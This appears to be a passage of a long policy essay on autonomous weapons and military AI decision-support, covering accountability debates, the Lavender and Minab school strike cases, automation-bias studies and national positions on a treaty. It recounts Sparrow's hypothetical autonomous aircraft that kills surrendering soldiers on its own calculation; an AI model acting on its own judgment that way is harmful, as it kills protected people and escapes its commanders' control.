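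In 2018 the ICRC described claims that autonomous weapons reduce the risk to civilians as contentious "in the absence of supporting evidence". Wartime use is unlikely to provide such evidence, since armies seldom release their logs. The burden of proof should fall on governments that want to use autonomous weapons against people. Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions already obliges its parties to check whether using a new weapon would be illegal.

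### Who answers for an unlawful strike

In *Killer Robots*, Robert Sparrow (2007) imagined an intelligent aircraft that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It does so because it has calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden, not because it has malfunctioned. Sparrow asked whom a court should try, and concluded that it could not fairly try anyone.

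The programmers may have warned the buyers that the aircraft could attack the wrong targets. If it also learns from experience, it will make choices the programmers could neither predict nor control, and Sparrow thought blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. The commanding officer ordered the mission, but the more autonomously the aircraft chooses its targets, the less fair it is to punish the officer for those choices. Nobody can punish the aircraft, because it cannot suffer. Sparrow compared it to a child soldier, who is too independent for any officer to control fully but too young to bear the blame.

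Sparrow argued that this matters because soldiers can kill justly only if someone can answer for the deaths. In his view, killing people without accepting responsibility treats them like vermin, and their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. Accidents for which nobody is to blame will happen in any war, but he thought it unethical to use a weapon that typically makes it impossible to hold anyone responsible.

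Sparrow's argument applies only to machines that form and revise their own aims, which most autonomous weapons today do not do. Sparrow accepted that using a merely unpredictable weapon is like firing long-range artillery, where the officer who orders the attack is responsible if shells land in the wrong place. The drones over Zaporizhzhia apparently searched for propane tanks because somebody had programmed them to, and nothing suggests they had aims of their own. An army would have a hard time justifying the use of a weapon that could choose its own aims.

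Other philosophers reject the argument even for such machines. Marcus Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that the military chain of command already provides a way to assign responsibility. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* denies that autonomous weapons are morally problematic in principle. Arkin thought that a human must always bear the responsibility, and that those who answer for a violation might include scientists, manufacturers and policymakers.

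Part of the difficulty is that "responsibility" can mean moral blame, criminal liability or the obligations of a state, and autonomy affects these differently.

Moral blame is often easy to assign. Officers who release a weapon over a town without knowing how it will behave are reckless, and they deserve blame for that even if they could not foresee which house it would hit. This largely answers Sparrow's worry about fairness, because they are blamed for the risk they chose to take. In Zaporizhzhia, people decided to send unsteered explosive drones to a petrol station close to homes. The case is harder when a careful officer's well-tested weapon makes a freak error. Perhaps nobody deserves blame then, but the same is true of some accidents with piloted aircraft.

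Criminal law leaves a larger gap. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge, so a court could convict a commander who knowingly sent an indiscriminate weapon into a crowded street, but usually not one who made an honest mistake. Commanders can also be guilty if they knew, or should have known, that a subordinate was going to commit a crime and did nothing to prevent it. That rule is hard to apply to autonomous weapons, because a munition is not a subordinate and cannot commit a crime. Heyns doubted that commanders would understand the programming well enough to justify convicting them. Pilots who make honest mistakes often escape punishment too, but autonomy makes it easier to plead ignorance. The programmer, the officer who loaded the target profile and the officer who chose the area may each have known only part of what went wrong.

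A state is responsible for what its armed forces do even if no individual is guilty, and launching an autonomous weapon is as much an act of those forces as firing a rifle. Victims may still get nothing, because they have to show whose weapon it was and find a court with jurisdiction over that state. Heyns noted that victims who sued the manufacturer instead would often have to do so in a foreign country, without the money to pay for the case. If an armed group launched the weapon, there may be no state to hold responsible.

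Türk argued in November that objects cannot be held accountable "when things go wrong". He is right, but no one proposes holding the weapons themselves accountable. The practical problem is how to stop the people behind them from blaming one another or the software.

Heyns suggested that armies could name the responsible person before each use, fit the weapons with recorders and review every lethal attack afterwards. He thought a digital trail might make a robot's actions easier to examine than a soldier's. An exploding drone would usually destroy its recorder, but its operators could still keep a copy of the software, the target profile and the launch order. A treaty could require all of this without banning the weapons, so the responsibility argument supports strict conditions better than it supports a ban.

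### Spread, escalation and deterrence

An attacker with a hundred pilots can fly only about a hundred piloted drones at once, however many it owns. If drones find their own targets, the limit is instead how many the attacker can buy or build. Ukraine's guidance modules, which still need a pilot, suggest that the hardware could be cheap.

Large-scale killing has also usually required many people to take part, and some of them refuse or desert. Heyns feared that governments would use autonomous weapons to suppress their own populations, and cited the observation that robots neither question their commanders nor stage coups. Arkin's ethical governor would not prevent this, because a government planning a massacre would leave it out. Arkin valued machines' lack of fear and anger, but they also lack compassion, and compassion has sometimes stopped soldiers from obeying orders to massacre people.

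Türk gave the worry about armed groups and criminals a legal basis. He argued that states' duty to protect their populations' right to life obliges them to limit the spread of potentially lethal weapons for unauthorised use. In his view, the most effective way would be to prohibit the development or deployment of autonomous weapons that target people. The argument is useful because it rests on an obligation that states already have and gives a government a reason to support a ban even if it trusts its own army.

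He had told the Human Rights Council in June that drone strikes killed more than 1,000 civilians in Sudan between January and May, according to The Straits Times' *Robot weapons must not become 'licence for atrocity crimes'*. The figure covers drone strikes in general, so it is better evidence of the harm cheap drones do than of what autonomy would add.

It is uncertain how far a treaty would keep autonomous weapons from armed groups. Such groups would not sign it, software is easy to copy, and hobbyists can buy the small computer that guides Russia's V2U. But armed groups also obtain weapons that states have made, and a treaty would reduce the number of those. Asaro pointed out that the bans on landmines and cluster munitions made them harder to manufacture at a profit, although some armies kept using them. A treaty would have this effect only if it covered development and transfer. Rules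 that covered only battlefield use would still allow manufacture. The CCW expert group cut the references to development from its elements text.

Another argument is that autonomous weapons make it easier to go to war. Heyns thought that the public might lose interest in wars that didn't endanger its own soldiers, and that governments would then start more of them. Even if each war killed fewer people, the total number of deaths could rise. An enemy with no soldiers to shoot at might retaliate against civilians. But remotely piloted drones already let governments fight from a safe distance, so autonomy adds fairly little to this danger. Russia and Ukraine also both use drones on a mass scale, and their war is still dangerous for soldiers on both sides.

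The risk of escalation is more closely tied to autonomy itself. Asaro compared it to the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when automated trading programs accelerated a fall of about 1,000 points, or 9 per cent, in the Dow Jones share index. Two navies with automatic weapons could face something similar if one side's system misread a manoeuvre and fired, and the other's fired back before an officer on either ship understood what was happening. The stock exchanges later cancelled some of the most absurd trades, but nobody can undo a missile strike. The analogy does not show how likely such an exchange of fire is.

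A ban on weapons that target people would do little to prevent that exchange, because the ships would be firing at missiles and at each other. Limits on where and when crews may use automatic mode would help more, as would a direct line between the two commands. The escalation argument therefore supports the second tier of the proposed treaty more than the first.

Supporters of autonomous weapons say that they are precise, keep soldiers out of danger and deter attack. Precision depends little on whether a person or the weapon chooses the target. A drone that a pilot has locked on to a truck can hit it as accurately as one that found the truck by itself, and as the ICRC noted, precision protects nobody if the information about the target is wrong. The ICRC also noted that remote control keeps soldiers away from the enemy too. It made an exception for defence against missiles and other threats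 that arrive too fast for people to respond, which is a good reason for a ban to exempt the guns that defend ships against missiles.

Deterrence is a more serious argument. A small country facing a large army can threaten invaders with thousands of cheap autonomous drones that jamming will not stop. If it gave them up while its neighbour kept them, it might invite an attack, and the neighbour can reason in the same way. Sparrow predicted in 2007 that once one country could deploy weapons that work without human oversight, all the others would have a powerful incentive to follow, because a weapon that waits for human approval is likely to lose to one that does not. If they all followed, none would gain a lasting advantage and each would have less time to stop a mistake. Deterrence is therefore a good reason for a government not to give up autonomous weapons on its own, but a much weaker reason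 to refuse a ban that its rivals would also obey.

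## Does a human decision protect civilians?

A person's approval protects civilians only if that person has a real chance of noticing that a target is wrong. This complicates Guterres's call for a ban, because the worst civilian harm so far linked to military AI involves decision-support systems, which propose targets for people to approve. The two main cases are Israel's bombing of Gaza and an American missile strike on an Iranian school in February 2026. Both militaries say that people made the final decisions. If so, a treaty limited to autonomous weapons would not have covered either case.

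### Lavender and the 20-second check

Lavender is Israeli software that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. The Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham revealed it in an investigation for +972 Magazine (2024). According to Dawn, his sources were six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked directly with AI that generated targets for assassination. They told him that in the first weeks of the war the army relied almost completely on Lavender, which marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians, and their homes, for possible air strikes.

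The Guardian published its own account, *'The Machine Did It Coldly'* (McKernan and Davies, 2024), at the same time. It gave the same figure and reported that, according to the officers, Israeli officials had permitted the killing of large numbers of civilians, particularly early in the war. Both reports rely on the same six officers, because Abraham had shared their testimony with the newspaper.

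The best-known claim is that one officer normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, long enough to make sure that the target was male. In an extract that Longreads (2024) published, this officer described the human role as often just a "rubber stamp". The army reportedly did not require officers to examine the raw intelligence or ask why Lavender had picked someone, although it knew that the software was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases.

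If that error rate held across the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people did not belong on it. Checking that a target is male would catch any women among them, but not a man with only a loose connection to a militant group. The 20 seconds are one officer's description of a personal routine, not an average for the army.

According to The Conversation, the Israeli military told the Guardian that it does not use an AI system to identify militants and that Lavender is "simply a database". Israeli experts cited by Vesti.bg say that analysts used AI-generated data only in the early stages of a decision.

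*Expedient or Reckless?* (Opinio Juris, 2024) notes that these accounts are partly compatible. In both, software can sort the names first. They differ on whether analysts then vetted each name before passing it to the team that handled the strike. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) says the reports of decisions made within seconds are probably incorrect. Citing a later Washington Post investigation, it attributes how Israel used Lavender to the level of confidence its commanders were willing to accept.

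A commander's earlier decision to lower the threshold for marking someone as a militant may have mattered more than the approving officer's haste. A lower threshold puts more people on the list, including more civilians, so every later check has more mistakes to find. Commanders also decided where to strike. +972 reported that a separate system, called "Where's Daddy?", alerted the military when marked people returned home, often to their families. Even an officer who spent an hour confirming a man's identity could have approved a strike that killed his children.

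### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reported that a UN mission counted 157 dead. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* reported that at least 123 of the dead were children. The missiles apparently flew to coordinates the US military had given them, so they were not acting as autonomous weapons.

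Public evidence shows that the site was recognisable as a school. It had its own website and stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, on land that had once been part of the base, according to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026). Commercial satellite images show that walls and separate entrances divided the school from the base by 2017. By 2018 the school had brightly painted walls and a football pitch.

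The Pentagon has not published its investigation, so most of the other details come from officials who spoke anonymously to news organisations. According to NDTV's summary of Bloomberg's reporting, officials said that intelligence analysts had noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, also reports that the analysts' note was missed. The main database continued to list the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility.

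The officials also blamed haste and staff cuts. The Trump administration wanted an overwhelming opening attack, which left less time to finalise targets. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, had cut the Pentagon's staff for preventing civilian harm by about 90 per cent. At Central Command, which ran the attack, that team had shrunk from ten people to one. None of these staff reviewed the site, and the rules did not require them to.

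The uncorrected listing went into the Maven Smart System, which recommended the school as a target for the first day of the war. Maven, made by the software company Palantir, combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence, ranks targets and suggests weapons for them. It can reduce hours of work to minutes. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

Accounts differ on how Maven contributed to the mistake. Bloomberg's sources said that some personnel relied on it too much and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. But three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained warnings to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials ignored them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Both accounts could be true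 if the warnings concerned only the age of a record, while staff expected the software to detect that a school had replaced a military building. If CNN's sources are right, though, the main failure was that officials in a hurry skipped a check that the software had prompted them to make.

Palantir told Bloomberg that nothing showed its software had caused the mistake, and that supplying the data and spotting flaws in the intelligence were not its job. According to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, the company has since built tools that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. This suggests that Maven could have done more checking than it did, though it is not an admission of fault.

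Maven also used Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic. Military Times wrote that Claude ranked targets and drafted legal justifications for strikes. *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, a New York Times report carried by the Oman Observer, said that Claude does not directly create targets. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike.

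The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* points out that no available reporting establishes that software decided by itself to attack the school. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that humans kept final authority over what to attack and when. In Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, former military officials blamed people because people had maintained the outdated data. Similar errors happened before this software existed. In 1999, NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after American planners relied on outdated maps and databases. Maven may still have made the error less likely to be caught, by letting a smaller staff process more targets in less time.

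A UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. It concluded that the United States had "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible to verify" the target. In March, Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) had likewise described the use of outdated intelligence as a failure to take all feasible precautions. A human decision of the kind Cooper described can therefore breach existing law.

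### Do people accept whatever the machine suggests?

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its accuracy warrants. People may act on the system's bad advice or overlook a problem because it gave no warning. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is to reject a machine's advice even when it is good, and it can be just as deadly. Kahn and colleagues note that the crew of the USS Vincennes rejected the combat system's correct identification of the Iranian airliner as civilian before shooting it down.

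*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) tested automation bias with a simulated drone war. Participants saw eight images for about two-thirds of a second each, with a symbol marking each place as enemy or civilian. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to remember whether it had been marked enemy or civilian. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random, and they could then change it and decide whether to fire a missile.

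In the first experiment, which had 135 participants, people reversed their judgement in 58 per cent of the cases where the robot disagreed, and their accuracy fell from 72 to 54 per cent. In the second, which had 423, they reversed it in 67 per cent of such cases, and their accuracy fell from 65 to 41 per cent. The robot's advice was no more accurate than chance, and it had told participants that it could be wrong.

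The participants were students and other members of the public. The researchers deliberately made the task difficult and stressed that it does not resemble real military procedures. Someone guessing from memory may reasonably defer to a partner that seems competent, so the result probably overstates how often a trained analyst with a clear picture would defer.

Kahn and colleagues found much less deference among future officers. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, had seven or ten seconds to classify each aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers compared them with 702 young, university-educated people from nine countries who had taken the same test in 2022.

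In the easier rounds, where the picture was clear enough to settle the answer, cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, and the public did so in 9.0 per cent. These are percentages of all trials, including those in which the AI was right. When the researchers counted only trials with wrong advice and adjusted for differences such as age and knowledge of AI, they estimated rates of about 8 per cent for cadets and 18 per cent for the public.

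They also reported that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials, which would make aversion far more common than automation bias. That figure is probably inflated, because the analysis seems to count cadets as rejecting advice when they kept an answer that the AI had just confirmed. With 236 cadets, five easy rounds each and AI advice in four-ninths of the rounds, one would expect about 524 trials with advice, including those in which the cadet and the AI already agreed. The analysis used 516.

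Better evidence of aversion to algorithms comes from Israel. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, reports two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, using a close replica of a real military targeting system. According to the abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), participants showed strong aversion to the algorithm, especially when a strike was likely to cause high collateral damage. One of the researchers wrote for the Carnegie Endowment (2026) that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the software.

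This is strong evidence that soldiers don't automatically trust AI. But people who distrust a system in general may still be unable to tell which of its suggestions are wrong. It is also easier to refuse a strike in an experiment than under pressure from a commander to find many more targets quickly.

Expertise may explain some of the difference between these studies. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of automation bias in nine studies but not in four others. The evidence was much weaker or absent when experts did realistic tasks from their own field. Several of the studies that found automation bias used online workers with no stake in the outcome. Training therefore probably helps, but accurate software can make supervision harder. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which people made more automation bias errors with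 a system that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied.

In both the drone simulation and the West Point test, participants could revise an answer only after receiving advice, so neither test could show whether people overlook an error when the software gives no warning. Bloomberg's sources described that kind of mistake in Minab, where staff allegedly took the absence of a warning to mean that a record was sound. Automation bias may not explain officers' reliance on Lavender. According to +972, the army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt its lists, and an officer who does what the army has approved isn't necessarily biased. Kahn and colleagues make a similar distinction, placing the fault with senior officers if they set procedures that require staff to trust an algorithm more than it deserves.

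### What would make approval more than a formality

The person approving a strike needs enough time to check it. If one person had reviewed 1,000 targets in 24 hours without a break, they would have had 86 seconds for each. But planners had selected many of the first day's targets before the war, so they could have spread the work over several weeks. Reviewing each target for half an hour would have taken 500 hours, or about a week's work for 13 people. Laurie Blank, a former special counsel at the Pentagon, told Bloomberg that rushing to hit pre-planned targets is different from acting quickly under attack, especially in an operation launched by choice.

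More time with the same record would probably not have saved the school. Semafor noted that reviewers who saw only the outdated information had little reason to doubt that the site was military. They needed independent information, such as the analyst's note from 2019 or a recent satellite image to compare with an older one. Civilians gain little protection from a second officer who reads the same summary, or from a careful estimate of civilian deaths by a planner who believes that a school is a barracks.

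Reviewers also need to know what the software has left out. In ordinary automation bias, a commander sees several plausible targets and gives too much weight to the one the system recommends. War on the Rocks (2026) warns of a different problem, in which the system removes alternatives before the commander sees them. IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems* likewise argues that a human may formally authorise force after the system has shaped the decision.

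Some safeguards are well known from civilian work. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that people make an independent judgement before they see the machine's advice, and that they record their reasons whether they agree or disagree with it. It also recommends manageable workloads and audits of approvals to detect rubber-stamping. Judging first is not enough by itself, since Holbrook's participants did so and still usually changed their judgement when the robot disagreed.

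The reviewer must also have the authority to refuse, and commanders must accept that refusals will mean fewer strikes. The Cove, an Australian Army website, argues that Australian doctrine does not settle what standard applies to a soldier who acts on an AI-derived recommendation. An army could test whether its reviewers exercise judgement by secretly adding known civilian sites to a practice target list. If they approved most of those sites, their approval of real targets would be weak evidence that those targets were not civilian.

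A limit on the number of targets would prevent a headquarters from approving more strikes than its staff could check. Armed forces will probably resist this condition most, because speed and smaller staffs are among the software's main attractions. Kahn and colleagues report that, with 20 people using Maven, an American army corps matched a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 support staff during the Iraq war. Some of the people whom such software replaces might have noticed signs of civilian use, such as a football pitch.

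### How supporters of a ban answer

Supporters of a ban largely accept that formal human approval can be inadequate. In its paper on military AI for UN discussions in June, Human Rights Watch (2026) warned that decision-support systems can degrade the human judgement needed to follow the law. It feared that civilians would be less protected as states substituted statistical outputs for legal assessments. Supporters see poor human control as a reason to improve it rather than remove it.

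Guterres also sees the two problems as connected. On 24 November he told the Security Council that current wars had become testing grounds for AI target selection and that algorithms played a growing part in lethal decisions, according to C5N. His remark that "the algorithm did it" must never be the answer applies to Maven as much as to an autonomous drone. He is right to reject this excuse, because people chose the data, the software and the pace of the attack.

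However, responsibility can go unassigned even when nobody blames an algorithm. The US military had evidence almost immediately that a strike had hit the school site, a US official told the Associated Press (2026). Investigators submitted their findings to Central Command in April, according to a CNN report carried by Egypt Independent. Trump said in July that he didn't think anybody would ever be able to say what happened, and by late October the Pentagon had still not published its inquiry. Keeping a person in charge makes it easier to assign responsibility, but the government must still be willing to do so.

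Supporters have a better answer to the comparison of deaths. The larger number of documented deaths linked to decision-support systems doesn't show that they are more dangerous per strike, because armed forces have used them for thousands of strikes, whereas Russia and Ukraine seem to have used drones that choose their own targets mainly in trials. People also had several chances to prevent the attack in Minab, though they missed them all. An autonomous weapon working from an equally bad target profile could make a similar mistake with nobody able to stop it after launch.

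The objection does reveal a weakness in a ban that requires only a human decision. An army could comply by adding an approval button to an autonomous drone and giving its operator three seconds to press it. To prevent this, the disputed treaty wording on human control would have to require conditions such as enough time, independent information and a manageable number of targets. Even then, a treaty limited to autonomous weapons would not cover decision-support systems such as Lavender and Maven. Governments would need separate rules for those systems, or would have to enforce their users' existing duty to verify targets.

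## Why do the United States, Russia and Israel oppose a binding treaty?

All three governments hold that international humanitarian law, including the duty to verify targets, already covers autonomous weapons well enough. They also have military reasons for avoiding new restrictions, which they discuss less openly. WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026) reported as the Review Conference opened that all three were set to oppose binding rules. India shares several of their objections. China says it would accept a ban, but its definition of the banned weapons is so narrow that it likely covers nothing any army owns.

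### The claim that existing law is enough

The laws of war apply to an attack whatever technology the attacker uses. Lawyers call such laws "technologically neutral", and the Lieber Institute's *CyCon 2025 Series* describes this neutrality as the main idea behind the common view that existing law already governs military AI. For example, a government may not send an autonomous drone to kill farmers, and no new treaty is needed to prohibit it.

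The United States set out the argument in full in its 2024 submission for Guterres's report. It argued that the law binds people, not machines, so a weapon does not itself have to distinguish soldiers from civilians. The person using it must make sure that the attack is lawful, and may rely on software to do so if that reliance is reasonable. Under draft rules that the United States wrote with six allies, including Britain, Japan and Australia, reasonable reliance requires users to act in good faith and with due diligence, which may depend on how well they can expect the software to perform, what alternatives they have and how urgent the situation is.

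Under that test, a ship's crew with a missile seconds away could rely on an automatic gun. An officer who had a day to plan an attack on a town and a piloted drone available would struggle to justify using a munition that often misidentified lorries as tanks.

The draft rules would also prohibit autonomous weapons designed to target civilians, to always cause excessive civilian harm, or to carry out attacks for which the people using them would not be responsible. The United States presents this as a two-tier approach. Its disagreement with treaty supporters is therefore about how strict the prohibitions should be and whether to put them in a treaty.

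Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol also requires its parties to determine, while they are developing or acquiring a new weapon, whether the law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Reviewers ask whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether soldiers can direct it at a military target and limit its effects. To answer the last question for an autonomous munition, they need tests that show how often the software misidentifies a bus as a troop carrier, and how fog, smoke or decoys affect its performance. They may then approve the munition only for certain uses, such as attacks far from any town.

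Reviews are a better check on careful governments than on careless ones, because each state reviews its own weapons and the Protocol does not oblige it to publish the results. An update can also change a weapon's behaviour after the review. The United States and Israel have never joined the Protocol. The Pentagon reviews weapons under its own directives, as Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) explains, and it can rewrite those directives. Russia is a party and says it conducts reviews under national procedures.

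Stop Killer Robots (2026) told the expert group in March that Article 36 makes weapons reviews a legal obligation. Türkiye, which shares the American preference for guidelines, objected even to wording taken from Article 36 because it has not joined the Protocol that contains it, according to a United Nations transcript of the debate on 31 August. It also said that most of the obligations under discussion had not become customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty. Its statement shows that governments satisfied with the existing law do not agree on what that law contains, although Türkiye could reply that the core duties of distinction, proportionality and precaution are enough without the rest.

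Supporters of a treaty accept that humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons, but Human Rights Watch argued in 2021 that it was inadequate because these weapons also raise problems of ethics, human rights, accountability and security. The law has no specific rule on whether software may select people to kill, how long a munition may search, or how well its user must understand it, so each army answers those questions for itself by applying general standards. The Holy See told the expert group that its concerns went well beyond compliance with that law, and asked for a specific prohibition on weapons that target human beings. No weapons review could satisfy that objection, because reviewers assess only whether a weapon is lawful.

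### The American case for guidelines

American opposition to a treaty predates Donald Trump's second term. In 2021, under Joe Biden, the US official Josh Dorosin told delegates in Geneva that the best way forward was "a non-binding code of conduct", as Gizmodo's *U.S. Opposes Autonomous Weapons Ban, Cites 'What About China' Argument* reported. Two years later the State Department said it was "not the right time" to start negotiating a treaty, according to Breaking Defense (2023). A senior diplomat quoted in Military Times' *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (2026) thought the position had hardened in the six months to September 2026.

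The United States set out its current case against a treaty in a working paper of 4 November, which the Bulgarian news site Vesti summarised from a Newsweek report. It proposed that the expert group spend five more years developing a non-binding instrument. It argued that governments could adopt non-binding rules faster than a treaty and update them as technology changed, and that a treaty would create a separate set of laws for only the countries that ratified it. It also argued that nobody had shown autonomous weapons to be indiscriminate or to cause excessive injury, and that autonomy, used well, could make attacks safer for civilians.

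The argument about speed is less convincing because Washington asked for five years. The point about separate laws is true, but it applies to every treaty that some countries don't join. The humanitarian argument is the most substantial. In its 2024 submission, the United States warned that new bans could hold back "smart" weapons and leave armies using "dumb" ones that endanger civilians more. That is a good reason not to ban every autonomous weapon, but the two-tier approach would ban only some.

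The United States also objects to the phrase "human control". In March 2026 its delegation proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead, the Lieber Institute reported. The 2024 submission gives the example of an operator who controls every part of a weapon but exercises hardly any judgement, only pressing a button by reflex whenever the weapon recommends a strike. Software can also take control away from people and still do what they want. For example, a US Air Force system takes over an aircraft that is about to fly into the ground and hands it back once the danger has passed.

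The button example is good, and it closely resembles what officers said about approving Lavender's targets. But it shows only that control is not enough. Control is still necessary, because an officer may need to call off an attack that was sound when it was launched.

### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The January 2023 version requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each strike. Senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before deployment, although defensive systems like the Phalanx are generally exempt.

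"Appropriate" is deliberately flexible. The Pentagon thinks less human involvement can be better when a gun has to stop an incoming missile. A munition searching a city would presumably need more, but the directive sets no minimum. The Lieber Institute article interprets the standard to mean that people must be able to intervene and override the weapon when necessary. The Pentagon may apply it that way, but the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon includes systems that operators cannot override.

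The directive also requires the armed forces to reduce the risk of "unintended engagements". These are attacks on people or objects that the commander did not mean to hit, including friendly troops, and attacks that do more harm to civilians than the law or the commander's orders allow. Commanders have a military reason to want this rule, because a weapon that hits the wrong targets is less effective.

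The rule's future is uncertain. In January 2026 the Pentagon issued a memo on AI that, according to Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026), "apparently removed" the requirement for human judgement. The directive itself remained. In mid-August the official list of Pentagon directives, the Department of War's *DoW Issuances*, still showed the text of 25 January 2023. (The Trump administration now calls the Defense Department the Department of War.)

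By then, however, the directive was due for revision, because a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, had ordered the Pentagon on 5 June to update it. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Trump's AI mandate* put the deadline at 90 days, which ran out in early September, and noted that the president also wanted to preserve the chain of command. A week after the order, the Democratic senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, to ask how the Pentagon would limit the risks if a new version sped up deployment, shortened testing or reduced human judgement (Gallego, 2026). NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reported similar worries among other Democrats in Congress.

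The United States recommends non-binding rules because governments can update them quickly. NSPM-11 shows that quick updates can also remove protections. A president who wanted to loosen a treaty obligation would have to withdraw from the treaty publicly or persuade other governments to amend it.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The Pentagon resisted limits on its use of AI in a dispute with Anthropic, which had a contract to provide it with the technology. Anthropic refused to let the military use its products for mass surveillance of US citizens or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted the right to "any lawful use" of them.

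On 27 February 2026 the Pentagon rejected Anthropic's limits, and Hegseth directed officials to designate the company a "supply chain risk". He soon signed an agreement with OpenAI, a competitor, which accepted the "any lawful use" condition. Anthropic had still kept its restrictions by early March, according to Human Rights Watch. The Lieber Institute noted in May that the OpenAI agreement refers to existing policy requirements for human control. How much protection that gives may depend on what happens to Directive 3000.09.

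The Pentagon may have objected only to a company setting limits on military operations, so the dispute does not prove that it planned to put Claude in an autonomous weapon. Anthropic's limit was also fairly narrow, as it did not rule out decision-support systems such as Maven, which reportedly still ran Claude when the war on Iran began the next day.

The words "any lawful use" are important to the treaty debate because, if a supplier accepts them, only the law and the military's own policy limit how the military uses the supplier's AI. The law has no specific rule on autonomous weapons, and the president has told the Pentagon to rewrite its policy.

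### Russia's objections

Russia agrees that people must answer for the use of lethal force. In its view, the commander who assigns a mission and orders its execution is responsible under the laws of war. But Russia thinks each state should decide how people exercise control, and it rejects "meaningful human control" as an international standard. The Lieber Institute's *No New Rules Needed* (2026) lists the measures Russia considers sufficient. They include realistic tests, trained operators, the ability to intervene or switch the weapon off, and limits on targets, area and time.

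Treaty supporters want much the same measures. The difference is that, under Russia's approach, no other government could object if Russia left one out.

Russia, like Arkin, also argues that well-designed autonomous weapons could improve compliance with the law. The Lieber Institute article responds with figures from Ukraine, where short-range drones killed 577 civilians and injured 3,288 in 2025, and casualties from them rose by 120 per cent in a year. Some of these drones trail a fibre-optic cable that cannot be jammed, so their pilots keep full control, and Russian pilots have used them to hunt civilians. The figures are weak evidence about autonomous weapons, because people flew most of the drones. They are better evidence against Russia's other claim, that existing law and national procedures are enough, since both were in place when the attacks happened.

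Russia wants to confine the discussion to the CCW. In October 2025 the Russian Foreign Ministry (2025) told the First Committee that it was interested in a substantive discussion of military AI. It called the CCW's expert group the "best suited platform" because, in its view, the group balances humanitarian concerns with legitimate defence interests, and said that moving the matter elsewhere would be "counterproductive". The United States also prefers the CCW. In its submission, it praised the expert group's military and legal expertise and warned that talks elsewhere could produce conflicting approaches.

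This argument has some merit, since fewer officers and military lawyers attend a disarmament committee in New York. But both governments can also block any decision in the CCW, which they could not do in the General Assembly. In 2022 Human Rights Watch named Russia and India as the states that, over the previous year, had most notably blocked proposals to negotiate.

### Israel and the definition

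Israel agrees with the United States that existing law is sufficient, but in the August debate it argued almost entirely about the definition of an autonomous weapon. It wanted to replace "can" with "designed to", so that a weapon would count as autonomous only if its makers intended it to identify, select and engage targets by itself. It also wanted to limit the definition to a weapon and its "integral" components. Weapons often rely on a great deal of outside information, and Israel said the draft might treat the sources of that information as parts of the weapon. Israel's wording would exclude external sources such as target databases and software like Lavender from the definition, although Israel did not mention them.

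Israel holds that a weapon is not autonomous if a person exercises judgement and selects the target. It accepts that a weapon is autonomous if people set only the characteristics of potential targets and the system then finds and attacks one, a criterion that Israel's own Harpy would meet.

Five governments asked for words that would have narrowed the definition. The last column gives the likely effect of each request.

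| Government | Words it wanted | What the definition might then leave out |
|---|---|---|
| United States | "with lethal force" | Weapons meant to injure or disable |
| Israel | "with lethal force" and "designed to" | Also weapons that can choose targets but whose makers say they were built for something else |
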